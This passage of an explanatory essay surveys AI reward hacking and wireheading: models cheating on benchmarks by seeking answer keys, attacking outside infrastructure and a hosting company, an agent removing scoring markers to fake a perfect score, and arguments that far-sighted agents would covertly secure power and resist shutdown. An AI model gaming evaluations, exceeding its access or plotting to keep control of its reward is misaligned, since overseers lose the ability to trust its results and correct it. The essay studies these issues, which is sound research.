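| Claude Opus 4.6 | An early version of MirrorCode, a set of programming tasks | About 80% of attempts | Tried to steal the grading rubric from the testing software |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | BrowseComp, a test of web research | 2 successful and 16 failed attempts | Worked out which test it was taking and looked for the answer key |
| Claude Opus 4.8 Max | SWE-bench Pro, a test of software repair | 63% of the successes among 731 runs | Retrieved a known solution instead of deriving one |

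In all three tests the scoring worked as designed, but the models submitted answers they had not worked out. The year's most serious incident followed the same pattern. In July 2026, OpenAI models broke out onto the internet and attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and benchmarks, apparently to cheat on a test they were taking.

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) looked for cheating in its own cybersecurity tests, where a model has to find a string of characters hidden in a simulated network. AISI's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* reports that every model it checked sometimes tried to cheat. According to The Decoder, GPT-5.4 had the highest rate, at 67 of 475 runs (14.1 percent), and Claude Mythos Preview had the lowest, at 7.8 percent. Common methods were searching the internet for solutions, attacking machines that were not the target, and probing the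 test software to see if it would leak the answer. AISI regards the figures as lower bounds because the AI monitor that read the transcripts may have missed some attempts.

A configuration error made one of AISI's tests impossible to solve. The model taking it tried to get into AISI's evaluation infrastructure by running code on an outside service, and set off a security alert. The attempt failed, but if it had succeeded, the model might have been able to change its score as well as read the answer, so this case is closer to wireheading than the others.

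Models may have rarely altered their scores in these tests mainly because they had little access to them. AISI keeps its scoring on separate, secured systems, and a model that can search the web can usually find an answer more easily than it can break into a scoring server. When Africa and Ting gave two models direct control of the score, both inflated it.

### Why the published rates are hard to compare

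Nishimura-Gasparian and colleagues tested models in eight settings and found that, in most of the settings, every model gamed the task at least sometimes. In one setting, a model had to summarize a set of articles, but one of the files was empty. Claude Sonnet 3.7 read the scoring program, saw that it checked only the format, and invented a summary. Most of the eight settings, including this one, involve exploiting a weak test.

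A customer-service setting is harder to classify. The model was supposed to send every customer a link to rate the conversation, and the researchers measured how much more often it withheld the link from angry customers than from friendly ones. Each rating that arrived would be genuine, but the model would be choosing which ratings its employer saw, so the record as a whole would be misleading, as it was with H59. Under the narrow definition this counts as wireheading, because the ratings are part of the reward channel.

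The same study compared four models before and after a stage of reinforcement learning that trains them to reason. Their rates of gaming rose by 32 to 170 percent. The average increase was 301 percent in coding settings and 43 percent elsewhere. The researchers suggest that the increase may have been larger in coding because much of the training consisted of coding problems.

Other benchmarks mix tampering with milder shortcuts. Thaman (2026) tested 13 frontier models and counted tampering with evaluation functions as one of several kinds of exploit. By Rogero's account, 72 percent of the exploits Thaman found came with an explicit written rationale, so these models were doing more than repeating a habit. In December 2026, the security company Gray Swan published cheating rates ranging from 0.8 percent for GPT-6.2 Astra to 62.8 percent for Gemini 3.8 Flash. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat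 Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) explains that the test has 25 scenarios and runs each variant five times. The test counts tampering with the scorer, but it also counts an agent that freed disk space by deleting a 9,100-megabyte file another team was using, so its overall rates cannot show how often models wirehead. *EvilGenie* (Gabor, Lynch and Rosenfeld, 2025) is better suited to that question because it detects edits to test files separately from hard-coded answers.

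Even the wording of a task can change the result. In *Reward-Hacking is potentially ill-defined*, Hoang (2026) told OpenAI's Astra that the test would measure "your ability" to beat the best chess programs. Astra used a chess engine in all 20 runs and never disclosed it in its final report. When Hoang added a definition that limited "your own ability" to the model's own knowledge and reasoning, Astra used the engine in none of 5 runs, and lost. Five runs are few, but the difference is large. Some of what evaluators count as cheating may be a reasonable reading of a vague instruction, although this does not excuse a model that alters how its own speed is measured.

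It is also unclear whether more capable models cheat more. AISI found no clear trend, and the studies that Rogero reviews disagree. The seven lowest rates in Gray Swan's test all belonged to models from OpenAI and Anthropic, which make some of the most capable models. But Anthropic wrote in 2026 that reward hacking during reinforcement learning becomes harder to reduce as models advance. These findings can all be true, because Gray Swan tested finished products, whereas the o3 versions that increasingly sided with the grader had received no safety training.

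## Agents that rewrite their own code, 2025 and 2026

A model that cheats on a test usually starts the next task unchanged. But since 2025, researchers have built agents that edit their own code and keep the edits, so a trick that raises a score can pass to later versions. *Darwin Gödel Machine* (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) describes a system that became much better at programming in its main experiments. In a side experiment, the system produced a version that cheated on its test.

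The Darwin Gödel Machine (DGM) is partly named after Schmidhuber's Gödel machine, which must prove that a change to its code will help before making it. Zhang and colleagues consider such proofs impossible in practice. For example, a tool for running tests may help an agent in one setting and confuse it in another. The DGM therefore makes each change first and then tests the result.

### How the Darwin Gödel Machine improves itself

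Each agent in the DGM is a folder of code built around a language model whose weights never change. The code contains the agent's instructions, its tools and its way of working through a task. The first agent had only two tools, one for running commands and one for viewing and overwriting whole files. Each round then goes as follows:

1. The system picks a parent from an archive of agents. It favours agents with high scores and few children, but every agent has some chance.
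2. The parent analyses the logs of its own tests and proposes one new feature.
3. The parent adds the feature to its own code, which creates a child.
4. The child attempts 10 programming tasks, and more if it does well.
5. The child joins the archive if it runs and can still edit code, even if it scored lower than its parent.

After 80 rounds over about two weeks, the best agent solved 50 percent of the tasks on SWE-bench, a test of software repair, compared with 20 percent for the first agent. On Polyglot, a test in several programming languages, the score rose from 14.2 to 30.7 percent. These gains came from ordinary engineering changes. Agents learned to edit particular lines instead of overwriting whole files, to attempt a task several times, and to have another model choose the best attempt.

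The agents may have merely adapted to the tests. *Hyperagents* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026), a follow-up paper, reprints the prompt for step 2, which includes the benchmark's private tests and an instruction to propose only general improvements. But the gains carried over to conditions that were not part of the run. When a newer model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, replaced the one used during the run, the first agent solved 19 percent of SWE-bench tasks and the best agent solved 59.5 percent. The best SWE-bench agent also scored 28.9 percent on Polyglot, about twice the first agent's score.

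Part of the measured gain on Polyglot was probably luck. The best agent scored 38 percent on the 50 tasks that the DGM used to compare agents, but only 30.7 percent on the full benchmark. The first agent scored about 14 percent on both. Choosing the top scorer from dozens of agents favours those that happened to suit those tasks.

The DGM also meets the definition of recursive self-improvement, at least in a modest form. In a comparison run, the first agent made all the edits, and the gains soon tapered off. The gains continued when improved agents made the edits, which suggests that these agents were better at improving code as well as at solving test problems.

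The agents could not change the benchmark, the language model, or the rules for picking parents and maintaining the archive. Lenat had protected part of Eurisko because its rules tampered with their scores. Zhang and colleagues, however, say they kept the DGM's search rules fixed because letting agents improve them too might have required far more computing power.

### A perfect score without a fix

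The side experiment concerned a fault in the language model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet. After a long session, it sometimes wrote out a command and its result as ordinary text without running the command. In one case it wrote that six tests had passed when it had run none.

Zhang and colleagues used the DGM to look for a way to stop agents from inventing tool use. Each agent's score was its average over three tasks. On each task, it could earn up to 1 point for avoiding invented tool use and, if it invented none, up to 1 more for using real tools throughout. The agent's code wrote special markers in the log whenever it actually used a tool. The scoring program detected invented tool use by searching the model's own text for those markers, which would appear there only if the model was imitating a tool.

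In a run of 150 rounds, agent 96 scored 1.67 out of 2 without cheating. Its ancestors had improved the logging and tried several remedies for the model's invented tool use, such as deleting it from the model's text. Agent 114 scored a perfect 2.0 after only two modifications, but it did not fix the problem. It had removed the markers that the scoring program used to detect invented tool use, despite an instruction not to change them.

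Zhang and colleagues call this "objective hacking". It is also wireheading in the narrow sense, because the markers were part of the reward channel. The scoring program was intact, and the agents could not see it while they edited their code. Hiding the program made this kind of hacking less frequent, but the agents could still influence their scores because the program relied on a log that their own code produced. H59 had exploited the same kind of weakness in Eurisko.

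The agent's reason for removing the markers is unclear. A comment in its new code describes the change as a switch to a structured format, so it may have been tidying the log. It still broke an explicit instruction, and the DGM would favour a high-scoring agent as a parent whatever its motive. This case shows that the DGM can produce both real improvement and wireheading, but we can't tell which is more common because the paper doesn't report how often agents tampered.

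### Hyperagents and the evaluator they could not edit

The DGM assumes that an agent which gets better at its test also gets better at rewriting itself. That is plausible when the test is programming, but an agent tested on poetry could write better poems without getting better at editing code. *Hyperagents* addresses this by putting two parts in one editable program. A task agent does the work, and a meta agent rewrites both the task agent and itself.

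The researchers tested whether the meta agents had become better at making improvements. They first ran the system on two other tasks, predicting whether conferences had accepted research papers and writing reward functions for a simulated robot. They then gave each resulting meta agent 50 rounds to produce a better agent for a new task, grading solutions to Olympiad mathematics problems. They kept the meta agent fixed during those rounds to measure only what it had already learned.

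| What they moved to the new job | Median gain in grading accuracy |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.00 |
| The task agent only | 0.10 |
| The meta agent only | 0.62 |
| Both | 0.63 |

Nearly all the benefit came from the meta agent, which is good evidence that a system can improve its ability to improve. But the gain is less impressive than it looks, because the first task agent scored zero for putting its answers in the wrong format, and some of the gain came from fixing that. The advantage of earlier experience also faded when the researchers let the meta agents keep changing for 200 rounds. Those with earlier experience reached 0.64 and those without it reached 0.61, a difference that was not statistically significant.

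Progress levelled off within a few hundred rounds, perhaps because the tasks and scoring never changed. The researchers acknowledge that their results "do not yet establish unbounded or self-accelerating improvement".

The evaluator, the test data and the language model were kept out of the agents' reach, partly to "prevent evaluation gaming". The agents built their own records of past scores and lessons. In one case the system detected that it was accepting 99 percent of papers and was right only 49 percent of the time, and a correction raised its accuracy to 63 percent. An agent that falsified these records would gain nothing, because the outside evaluator would still determine its score.

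In most experiments, the rule for picking parents was also off limits. It gives each agent a weight, and an agent's chance of becoming a parent is its share of the total weight:

weight = 1/(1 + e^(−10 × (score − midpoint))) × 1/(1 + number of children)

The midpoint is the average of the three highest scores. Suppose an archive holds three honest agents with scores of 0.6, 0.5 and 0.4. If we ignore the number of children each agent has, the best one has a 49 percent chance of becoming the next parent. If a fourth agent then cheats to get a score of 1.0, it has a 69 percent chance, and the best honest agent's chance falls to 19 percent. The cheating agent's chance will fall as it has children, but they may inherit the code that produced the false score.

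The researchers also let the agents rewrite this rule, starting from one that picked parents at random. The average test score was 0.43 with random picking, 0.49 with the agents' own rules and 0.53 with the human-designed rule, though these differences were not statistically significant. In every run, the agents invented versions of a standard search method that balances strong candidates against neglected ones.

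In this experiment, the newest agent picked the next parent, so a rule that always picked its own author could have passed from parent to child indefinitely. None of the rules the researchers describe did this. But they ran the experiment only five times, and the agents still could not change their scores, so *Hyperagents* is weak evidence about what such agents would do if they controlled the evaluator.

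Other successors also change how the search works. According to *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems*, the Huxley-Gödel Machine guides its search with a measure based on all of an agent's descendants. That could help with agents that score poorly themselves but have later descendants that do well. Live-SWE-Agent rewrites its tools while working on a task.

### How much AI speeds up AI research

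The agents in these experiments changed the code around a language model but never its weights. AI companies change the weights too, by training new models, and existing models now do much of that work.

In June 2026, Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reported that Claude had written more than 80 percent of the code the company added to its main codebase in May. Before February 2025, the share was in the low single digits. The typical engineer was adding eight times as much code a day as in 2024, though Anthropic says this is "almost certainly an overstatement of the true productivity gain", because the figure measures quantity and not quality. In a poll of 130 research staff, the median estimate was that AI let them produce about four times as much, but Anthropic thinks the true figure was somewhat lower.

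Anthropic also gives each new model the same programming test, which is to speed up the code that trains a small AI model as much as possible. Claude Opus 4 made it about 3 times faster in May 2025, and Claude Mythos Preview made it about 52 times faster in April 2026. A skilled person needs four to eight hours to make it 4 times faster. The speedup depends on how inefficient the starting code was, so this result does not mean Anthropic can train its real models 52 times faster.

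Claude's success rate on its most open-ended programming tasks reached 76 percent in May 2026, up 50 percentage points in six months. Another copy of Claude judged which sessions had succeeded. Africa and Ting's models inflated their grades when those grades were their reward, but Anthropic presents Claude's judgments only as a measurement. A judge similar to the model it is judging may still miss the same mistakes.

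OpenAI published two reports on the subject in 2026. The first, *Research acceleration* (September), announced that the company had built an "automated research intern", a system that can carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction. By mid-August, OpenAI's research organization was using 3.1 workdays of agent effort for every workday of human labour. But on tasks that would take a person four to eight hours, more than half of the agents' successes needed at least one human intervention.

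The second report, OpenAI's *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (2026), appeared in November and estimated that agents completed 46 percent of two-to-four-hour research tasks unaided in October, up from 23 percent in March. The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026) specifies that researchers had delegated these tasks, and people presumably delegate work they expect agents to manage. Udinmwen's *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (2026) reports that agents succeeded at 79 percent of checks on training runs but failed at 75 percent of complex coding tasks for inference (running a finished model).

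If a project consists of five such tasks in a row, each with a 46 percent chance of success, and nobody corrects a failure, the whole project would succeed about 2 percent of the time. In March, at 23 percent a task, it would have succeeded less than 0.1 percent of the time. This calculation exaggerates the difficulty because it treats the tasks as independent and allows no second attempts. But an agent can retry a failed task only if the failure is detected, which again requires a reliable evaluator.

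Anthropic said in its stock-market filing that it "may imminently meet" a threshold in its safety policy. To meet it, AI capabilities must be advancing twice as fast as in the fastest sustained period before AI contributed much to the research, and AI's own contribution must be a plausible cause. In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026), Ajeya Cotra of METR concludes, after reading a METR investigation of the company, that Anthropic had probably already crossed the threshold. Cotra adds that if the acceleration compounds, a naive extrapolation implies superintelligence within a year.

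That depends on whether the speed-up extends to the hardest parts of research. *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research*, published in August 2026, objects that most tests use narrow tasks whose success is easy to verify. Its researchers gave agents the main questions from two unpublished papers and thousands of dollars of computing credit, and found that the agents could not yet do this kind of research. Two papers are a small sample, and models have improved since. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, add that the abilities most relevant to AI research are getting harder to measure.

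### Why a company differs from a lone program

In the DGM, an agent's chance of having descendants depends on its benchmark score. In an AI company, people choose the problems, models write code and run experiments, and both people and automated tests check the results before anyone trains a new model. OpenAI reports that its staff still set research priorities and decide whether to scale up, pause or release a system. High-level planning makes up a minimal share of what its agents write. This arrangement has many outside judges, so it doesn't meet Mahoney's challenge on SL4 to find a program that improves itself without one.

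Having more than one judge makes a misleading score easier to catch. In an Anthropic experiment, agents worked on how a weaker model could supervise a stronger one. The score measured how much they closed the gap between the weak supervisor's performance and that of a strong model trained on correct answers. Two human researchers closed 23 percent of the gap in about a week. The agents closed 97 percent, using 800 hours of combined working time and about $18,000 of computing. A lone program with only the score to go on would have rated the problem as nearly solved, but the agents' result did not transfer cleanly to full-sized models.

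People can also stop the process. In July 2026, after OpenAI discovered that its agents had compromised its research infrastructure, it temporarily shut down a service it used for training. It also paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on the latest models it intended to release. Cheating by AI thus slowed AI development, but only because people responded to it. Such restrictions can have limited effect. When OpenAI tightened security around its Astra model in August, the computing power devoted to that class of model fell by 59 percent the following week, but increased work on other models offset about 85 percent of the drop.

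Kahn (2026) reports in *OpenAI details how AI is accelerating its own work* that OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, called for a voluntary slowdown and mandatory safety rules at about the time of the September report.

Human judges also slow the work down unintentionally. At Anthropic, Claude writes code faster than engineers can review it, so an automated Claude reviewer now reads every proposed change. In a retrospective test, that reviewer would have caught about a third of the bugs behind past incidents on Anthropic's chatbot site. It is a useful extra check as long as people still review the code too. If they stopped, Claude would both write and judge the code that helps build its successors, which would bring the company closer to the case of a lone program that judges its own improvements.

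## Would a machine that wireheads stop improving itself?

Wireheading looks most likely to come before runaway self-improvement in a lone program that judges its own changes. Nobody in the mailing-list debates set out the full argument for that ranking, though John Clark came close in 1998. Put as strongly as possible, it has six steps:

1. A machine has to be able to change its own workings, whether it is going to wirehead or improve itself.
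2. Changing a score takes a small edit, sometimes one line of code, and brings the highest score possible.
3. Becoming more capable takes many edits. Most of them fail, and each success raises the score only a little.
4. A search that follows the score keeps whatever raises it most.
5. Such a search will therefore find and keep the edit to the score before the machine has become much more capable.
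6. A machine with a perfect score has nothing left to gain, so it stops improving itself.

### Which outcome a search finds first

A machine may be able to change some parts of its setup and not others, which step 1 doesn't allow for. In the main experiments with the Darwin Gödel Machine, agents could rewrite their own code but could not change the benchmark that scored them. A machine can also wirehead without changing itself at all, for example by freezing a thermometer. Designers can therefore make wireheading easier than self-improvement, or the reverse, by choosing what to lock.

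Step 2 is right about some systems. In the Darwin Gödel Machine's side experiment, for example, the agent that cheated needed only two modifications to get a perfect score. But if the scores are stored on a separate, secured server, changing them is hard. A machine might have to become far more capable before it could wirehead, which would reverse the ranking.

Step 5 assumes that small edits are easy to find. Suppose a program tries random edits to itself, of which 1 in 100 makes it slightly more capable and 1 in 10,000 jams its score at the maximum. In 1,000 tries it will find about 10 improvements and have a 10 percent chance of jamming its score. In 10,000 tries it will find about 100 improvements, and the chance of a jam is 63 percent. By 50,000 tries the chance is over 99 percent. Many improvements come first here, but no later edit can beat a jammed score, so the search never moves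 on. The argument therefore makes too strong a claim about timing, but there is better support for its claim that a search like this will end in wireheading if it runs long enough and nobody removes the jammed versions.

Step 4 describes trial-and-error learning and evolutionary search, but not a machine that, like the realistic agent in Everitt and colleagues' proofs, foresees what an edit would do and judges the result by its current goals.

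### Designs that seem immune

Tomasik expects many sophisticated machines to be of this second kind. A simple reinforcement learner might wirehead by accident, like a light-seeking robot that presses itself against a bulb forever, but it would accomplish little else. Tomasik thinks the outcome for cleverer machines depends on whether the machine evaluates an action before or after taking it, much as in those proofs.

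Tomasik proposes separating the part of the machine that forms beliefs from the part that chooses actions, and ruling out actions that tamper with beliefs. Animals have a rough version of this separation. An animal running from a predator can't decide to believe it is relaxing on a beach, because its brain gives it no direct control over its beliefs. However, a machine that improves itself has to rewrite the parts that hold its beliefs and goals, so the separation can't be permanent. Tomasik thinks the machine would use its unmodified parts to check every such change. But Tomasik also mentions having heard of real AIs that wireheaded, and allows that wireheading may be more common than this reasoning suggests.

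Yampolskiy doubts that checking would be enough, because no machine can predict the consequences of its changes perfectly. He argues that even a superintelligence that judged 99 percent of proposed changes to its reward function correctly would go astray as soon as someone turned it on, because it would make trillions of decisions a second.

That overstates the problem, since few of those decisions would be about rewriting its goals, and a machine with backups could undo some of its mistakes. But the arithmetic does show why even rare errors matter over a long chain of changes. At 99 percent accuracy, and if errors are independent, a machine has a 37 percent chance of getting through 100 changes without a mistake and a 0.004 percent chance of getting through 1,000. To have the same 37 percent chance over a million changes, it would need an error rate of one in a million. Most mistakes would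 not be wireheading, though, since a machine could also damage its goals in ways that bring it no extra reward.

Yampolskiy describes another weakness that better prediction would not fix. A machine's goals refer to things in its model of the world, and it may have to replace that model as it learns. If a goal refers to something the new model doesn't contain, the machine has to decide what that goal now means and might choose a meaning that is easy to satisfy. Judging the change by its present goals would not help much if those goals no longer make sense.

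Stuart Armstrong, who had answered Mahoney's challenge on SL4, suggested that a machine could also wirehead because one part of it became much more capable than the rest. Suppose one part of a machine generates plans, another predicts their results, a third rates those results and a fourth picks the plan with the highest rating. The designers want the fourth part to choose good plans, but it is only programmed to choose highly rated ones. If it became very capable, it might pick plans that make the rating part give higher ratings later, or that rewire the rating part altogether. The machine as a whole would then wirehead, even though its goals were about the outside world.

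One reply is that the choosing part has no incentive to seek high future ratings if its designers built it only to make the current decision well. This is a good answer for a part with such a narrow job, but it is less reassuring for one that learned its job from ratings received over a long period. H59 is a small example of a part that gained at the expense of the whole, and self-improvement may well strengthen some parts of a machine before others.

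### Hackable rewards as a safety valve

If wireheading comes first, that might be good news. Yampolskiy reports a belief that any system able to understand and change itself would fake its reward and do nothing useful, so nobody would have a reason to pay for one. In a bolder version of this view, hackable rewards act as a safety valve. Superintelligence would take a long process of training, and at any point a system might find an easy way to fake its score. As long as faking is easier than getting smarter, systems would stall while they are still harmless. If so, safety researchers who make rewards harder to hack in ordinary products, such as self-driving cars, could be removing an obstacle to superintelligence.

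Developers would probably remove a machine that wireheads anyway, because they want machines that do useful work. When a system fakes its score, they fix the flaw or try another design. As the law professor Peter Salib notes in *AI Will Not Want to Self-Improve* (2024), developers discard AIs that show outward signs of wireheading early in training. That leaves systems that don't wirehead and any that do so unnoticed.

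Yampolskiy expects machines that wirehead to stagnate while their rivals go on improving, so some machines could wirehead without stopping progress overall. This competitive pressure applies to machines up to about human level, but a superintelligence with no rivals would not face it.

Language models have kept improving despite reward hacking. According to *Reward hacking is becoming more sophisticated and deliberate in frontier LLMs*, older systems mostly stumbled on their hacks, whereas recent models often reason about how people will evaluate them and then try to get a high score, sometimes in several steps. Most of this is reward hacking in the broader sense rather than wireheading, and developers keep correcting it, so it does not show what a model would do if it could change its own score and nobody intervened. Still, cheating and ability have increased together, which we would not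 expect if cheating reliably stopped models from improving.

### Protecting a perfect score

A more serious objection to the safety valve is that an agent with a perfect score could still lose it later. Cohen, Hutter and Osborne (2022), in *Advanced Artificial Agents Intervene in the Provision of Reward*, argue that a sufficiently advanced agent would try to take and keep control of its reward.

Michael Cohen explains the argument in Hear This Idea's *Michael Cohen on Input Tampering in Advanced RL Agents*, a podcast interview. Imagine a magic box that displays a number from 0 to 1 for how good the world is. A camera reads the number, and a computer passes it to an agent as its reward. The argument then goes as follows:

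1. The agent looks for explanations of its past rewards. Two fit equally well, that reward is the number on the box and that reward is the number the camera sees.
2. The agent can test them by holding a piece of paper with a different number in front of the camera.
3. Its reward matches the paper, so the agent concludes that what the camera sees is what counts.
4. The best plan is now to control what the camera sees for as long as possible, and to stop anyone from interfering.

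An interviewer suggested putting paper in front of the camera a few times during training and telling the agent that those rewards do not count. Cohen replied that the trainers would need some signal to tell the agent this, such as a button. The agent could then adopt a slightly longer explanation, that reward is what the camera sees when nobody is pressing the button. Cohen thought it worth investigating whether designers could make that explanation so complicated that the agent never considers it.

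The interviewers also asked why the agent would take over the world when changing a line of its own code is so much easier. Cohen answered that people would notice and shut the agent down, so it needs to do both. Even if it were already 99.9999 percent sure of full reward for the next million years, it would act to raise that to 99.99999 percent, for instance by building defences against comets.

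If the agent considered editing its estimate of its own survival instead, so that it felt safe without doing anything, it would have to judge that edit by its present estimate, and by that estimate the edit would not make it any safer. Yudkowsky used the same reasoning in 2001 to explain why a machine might refuse to wirehead, but here it implies that a wireheading machine would be more dangerous.

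How far ahead the machine looks makes a large difference, as an example with invented numbers shows. Honest work earns a machine 0.5 a day. If it jams its score at 1 immediately, people switch it off after 10 days. Alternatively, it can work honestly for 100 days while secretly securing its power supply and its score, and then collect 1 a day forever. The table gives the discounted total for each plan with two daily discount factors:

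| Plan | Total if γ = 0.9 | Total if γ = 0.99 |
|---|---|---|
| Work honestly forever | 5.0 | 50.0 |
| Jam the score immediately | 6.5 | 9.6 |
| Prepare for 100 days, then jam it | 5.0 | 68.3 |

The short-sighted machine jams its score and people switch it off, as the safety-valve view predicts. The far-sighted machine prepares, and becoming more capable would help it do so. But if a failed attempt gets it switched off on day 100, preparing beats honest work only when the attempt is more likely than not to succeed.

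Step 6 therefore fails for a far-sighted machine that can expect to win. Such a machine might still stop improving itself, but only after people had lost the power to interfere. Cohen points out that once a machine is nearly certain of full reward, trying anything new, such as taking its own computer apart, risks a great deal for almost no gain. A machine whose score has no upper limit would not have this reason to stop. Yampolskiy describes one that turns the matter of the universe into memory to store an ever larger number.

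Cohen's argument is about machines that could already take over the world, so it does not explain how a machine would become that capable. On the podcast, Cohen said that a weaker agent would have little reason to try anything that looked bad, because people would shut it off. So a far-sighted reward-seeker would behave like a good worker while it was weak, and people might keep making it more capable.

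### The six assumptions and their critics

The argument rests on six assumptions. In *AI X-risk >35% mostly based on a recent peer-reviewed argument*, an essay on the chance that AI causes an existential catastrophe, Cohen gives deliberately optimistic odds that each one fails for a given share of very advanced agents:

| Assumption about a sufficiently advanced agent | Where it could fail | Cohen's odds that it fails |
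|---|---|---|
| It thinks of explanations for its reward at least as well as people would | A narrow system that does one job without asking where reward comes from | 10%, for at least 5% of agents |
| It weighs the costs and benefits of learning rationally | A very pessimistic agent, or one that stays close to imitating people | 40%, for at least 40% of agents |
| It is not strongly biased against the idea that reward is the signal itself | A chess program that has only ever seen chess positions | 25%, for at least 35% of agents |
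| It can test that idea cheaply | A short-sighted agent, or one that has stopped learning | 30%, for at least 30% of agents |
| Taking control of its reward is possible | An agent sealed in a room with its human operator | 15%, for at least 10% of agents |
| It can beat people in a contest for control if winning is possible | An agent no better than people at strategy | 5%, for at least 1% of agents |

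The argument doesn't apply to an agent that breaks even one of its assumptions. But Cohen sees only a 10 percent chance that every dangerously capable agent will break at least one if people build such agents without trying to make them do so. Including other routes to survival, such as well-enforced laws, Cohen puts the chance of survival at no more than 61 percent. These figures are personal judgements, and combining them doesn't make them more reliable, but they help identify designs worth pursuing. Cohen and Hutter, in *Imitation Learning is Probably Existentially Safe*, argue that even advanced systems that learn by imitating people would probably not cause human extinction.

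The main dispute is whether trained systems aim at reward at all. Alex Turner and others have argued that training uses reward to select a system's behavior, and that the system itself need not aim at reward. One of the podcast's interviewers compared this to breeding dogs. A breeder who keeps the best performer from each litter will get good performers, but the dogs don't have to know that anyone is selecting them.

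Cohen replies with the example of an agent that has to play a series of unfamiliar video games, 50 times each. To do well, it must work out early what counts as success in each game and then pursue it. Cohen thinks this amounts to seeking reward, and that an agent that has learned to do so in games will at least consider it elsewhere. Cohen answers the objection that people don't spend their lives chasing dopamine by arguing that many human desires are inborn. For example, people feel sexual attraction before they have had any experience that could have rewarded it.

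Cohen's example shows that a general agent must be able to find out what earns reward, but finding that out is different from wanting the reward. A monk may know that a drug would feel better than any meditation, and refuse it because it would change what he cares about. Whether a machine seeks reward or refuses it as the monk does depends on its training. OpenAI's o3 moved toward Cohen's prediction. By late in its training, whether it broke a promise depended heavily on what it believed its grader rewarded.

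Using other machines as guards may not help. Cohen argues that if the guards also want reward, a more advanced machine could offer them permanent full reward in return for not interfering, and they would have no reason to refuse. This assumes the guards believe the offer. It also assumes they want reward, which is the point in dispute.

### Giving the machine its reward

Some developers might try to make use of a machine's desire for reward. Redwood Research's *Fail safe(r) at alignment by channeling reward-hacking into a "spillway" motivation* proposes that developers prepare a harmless form of reward-seeking in case training sometimes reinforces reward hacking. A model that learns to hack would ideally develop this motive instead of a desire for long-term power. Developers could then satisfy the motive when people use the model, which might make it cheat less on work that is hard to check.

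In a related proposal, *The case for satiating cheaply satisfied AI preferences* argues that if an AI wants something easy to provide, such as a high reward, developers should consider providing it as long as they don't catch the AI behaving dangerously. Refusing could needlessly turn a cooperative AI against them.

These proposals are more modest than the safety-valve view, since they do not rely on the machine stalling. They could work for a machine that mostly wants reward soon and does not mind who controls it, but not for Cohen's agent, which wants to be certain of its reward for the next million years. That agent would value a developer's promise only as far as it trusted the developer to keep it, and taking control might seem safer.

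### Salib's reason to decline self-improvement

A wireheading machine might stop improving itself because it already gets all the reward it can. Salib gives a different reason, which is that a more capable successor could endanger the AI that builds it. The successor may have other goals and the power to pursue them, the same problem people face when they build AI. In Salib's example, an AI that makes paper clips builds a stronger one to collect steel, and the new machine starts to dismantle the hardware its creator runs on.

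Copying the original reward function into the successor would not solve this. Salib's paper-clip machine might have come to value bending metal because that earned reward in training. A successor with the same reward function might discover that casting clips is faster, and come to value casting. It would make more paper clips, but it would fail by the first machine's values. Real systems do learn the wrong goal like this. Researchers trained an AI to open chests in a setting where keys were scarce. In a setting with twice as many keys as chests, it still collected all the keys, including those it could not use.

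Salib's prediction depends on the order in which an AI gains three abilities: seeing the risk, improving itself, and controlling a successor's goals. Of the six possible orders, Salib considers the one listed here the most likely, because most people can understand the risk, few can improve the best AI, and nobody knows how to control a successor's goals reliably. An AI that developed in this order would refuse to improve itself until it could reliably control its successor's goals. Salib therefore expects progress to level off at about human level, "at least if AIs have their way".

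Critics have several replies:

- Many upgrades carry little risk to a machine's goals, such as faster processors, a better model of the world, or temporary copies that delete themselves after finishing a task. Salib answers that such upgrades bring smaller gains, that building new hardware might attract attention, and that copies with selfish goals would become rivals.
- A machine that expects people to replace it has less to lose by taking a chance on a successor.
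- A machine might simply take the risk, as people are doing now. Salib thinks AIs could avoid an arms race more easily than people can, perhaps by reading one another's code.
- People can do the improving themselves, whatever the AI wants. Salib accepts this, but suggests that AIs might secretly sabotage the research.

The first reply matters most for wireheading. A machine with the simple goal of keeping one number in one memory cell high could perhaps check more easily than most that an upgrade preserved its goal. But if it learned that goal in training, the goal may be spread across billions of weights that it cannot read, and a successor might protect its own number instead of the original machine's.

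In 2026, models at Anthropic and OpenAI were already doing much of the work of building their successors, which does not fit the predicted plateau well. This is only a weak test of Salib's argument, because people assigned the work and decided which models to train. But it suggests that AI can speed up the development of its successors well before anyone leaves that decision to the AI.

### The cases side by side

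The table lists the main cases from the earlier sections. For systems that existed only on paper, the last column gives what their authors predicted or proved.

| Case | What could be modified | Who held the evaluator | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Eurisko, before Lenat protected part of it | Its rules, and the records of which rule had made each discovery | The program, with Lenat reviewing the results each morning | Some useful new rules, and wireheading by H59 |
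| Yudkowsky's Friendly AI, 2001 (on paper) | Everything, including its goals | The AI, judging by its present goals | It would refuse to wirehead |
| Hibbard's happiness-driven machine, 2001 (on paper) | The people whose happiness was its reward | A recognizer that read people's faces and voices | It would alter people to make them easier to satisfy |
| Mahoney's chess players, 2008 (on paper) | Their own code | The players themselves | A player might kill its opponent instead of playing better |
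| Ring and Orseau's delusion box, 2011 (on paper) | What the agent observes | The agent, using those observations | Three of the four types of agent would use the box to fake success |
| Everitt and colleagues' agents, 2016 (on paper) | Their utility functions | The present utility function for the realistic agent, the future one for the hedonistic agent | The realistic agent keeps its goals and the hedonistic agent wireheads |
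| Africa and Ting's self-grading models, 2025 | Their weights, through training | The model that was doing the task | Both models inflated their grades |
| Darwin Gödel Machine, main experiments, 2025 | The agents' code | A fixed benchmark outside their reach | Real improvement, from 20 to 50 percent on SWE-bench |
| Darwin Gödel Machine, side experiment, 2025 | The agents' code, including the log it produced | An outside program that relied on that log | One agent improved honestly and another wireheaded |
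| Hyperagents, 2026 | The agents' code, including the part that rewrites it | An evaluator outside their reach | Real improvement that levelled off |
| AI companies, 2026 | The code and weights of new models | Staff, automated tests and AI reviewers | Faster research, and some models that cheated on tests |
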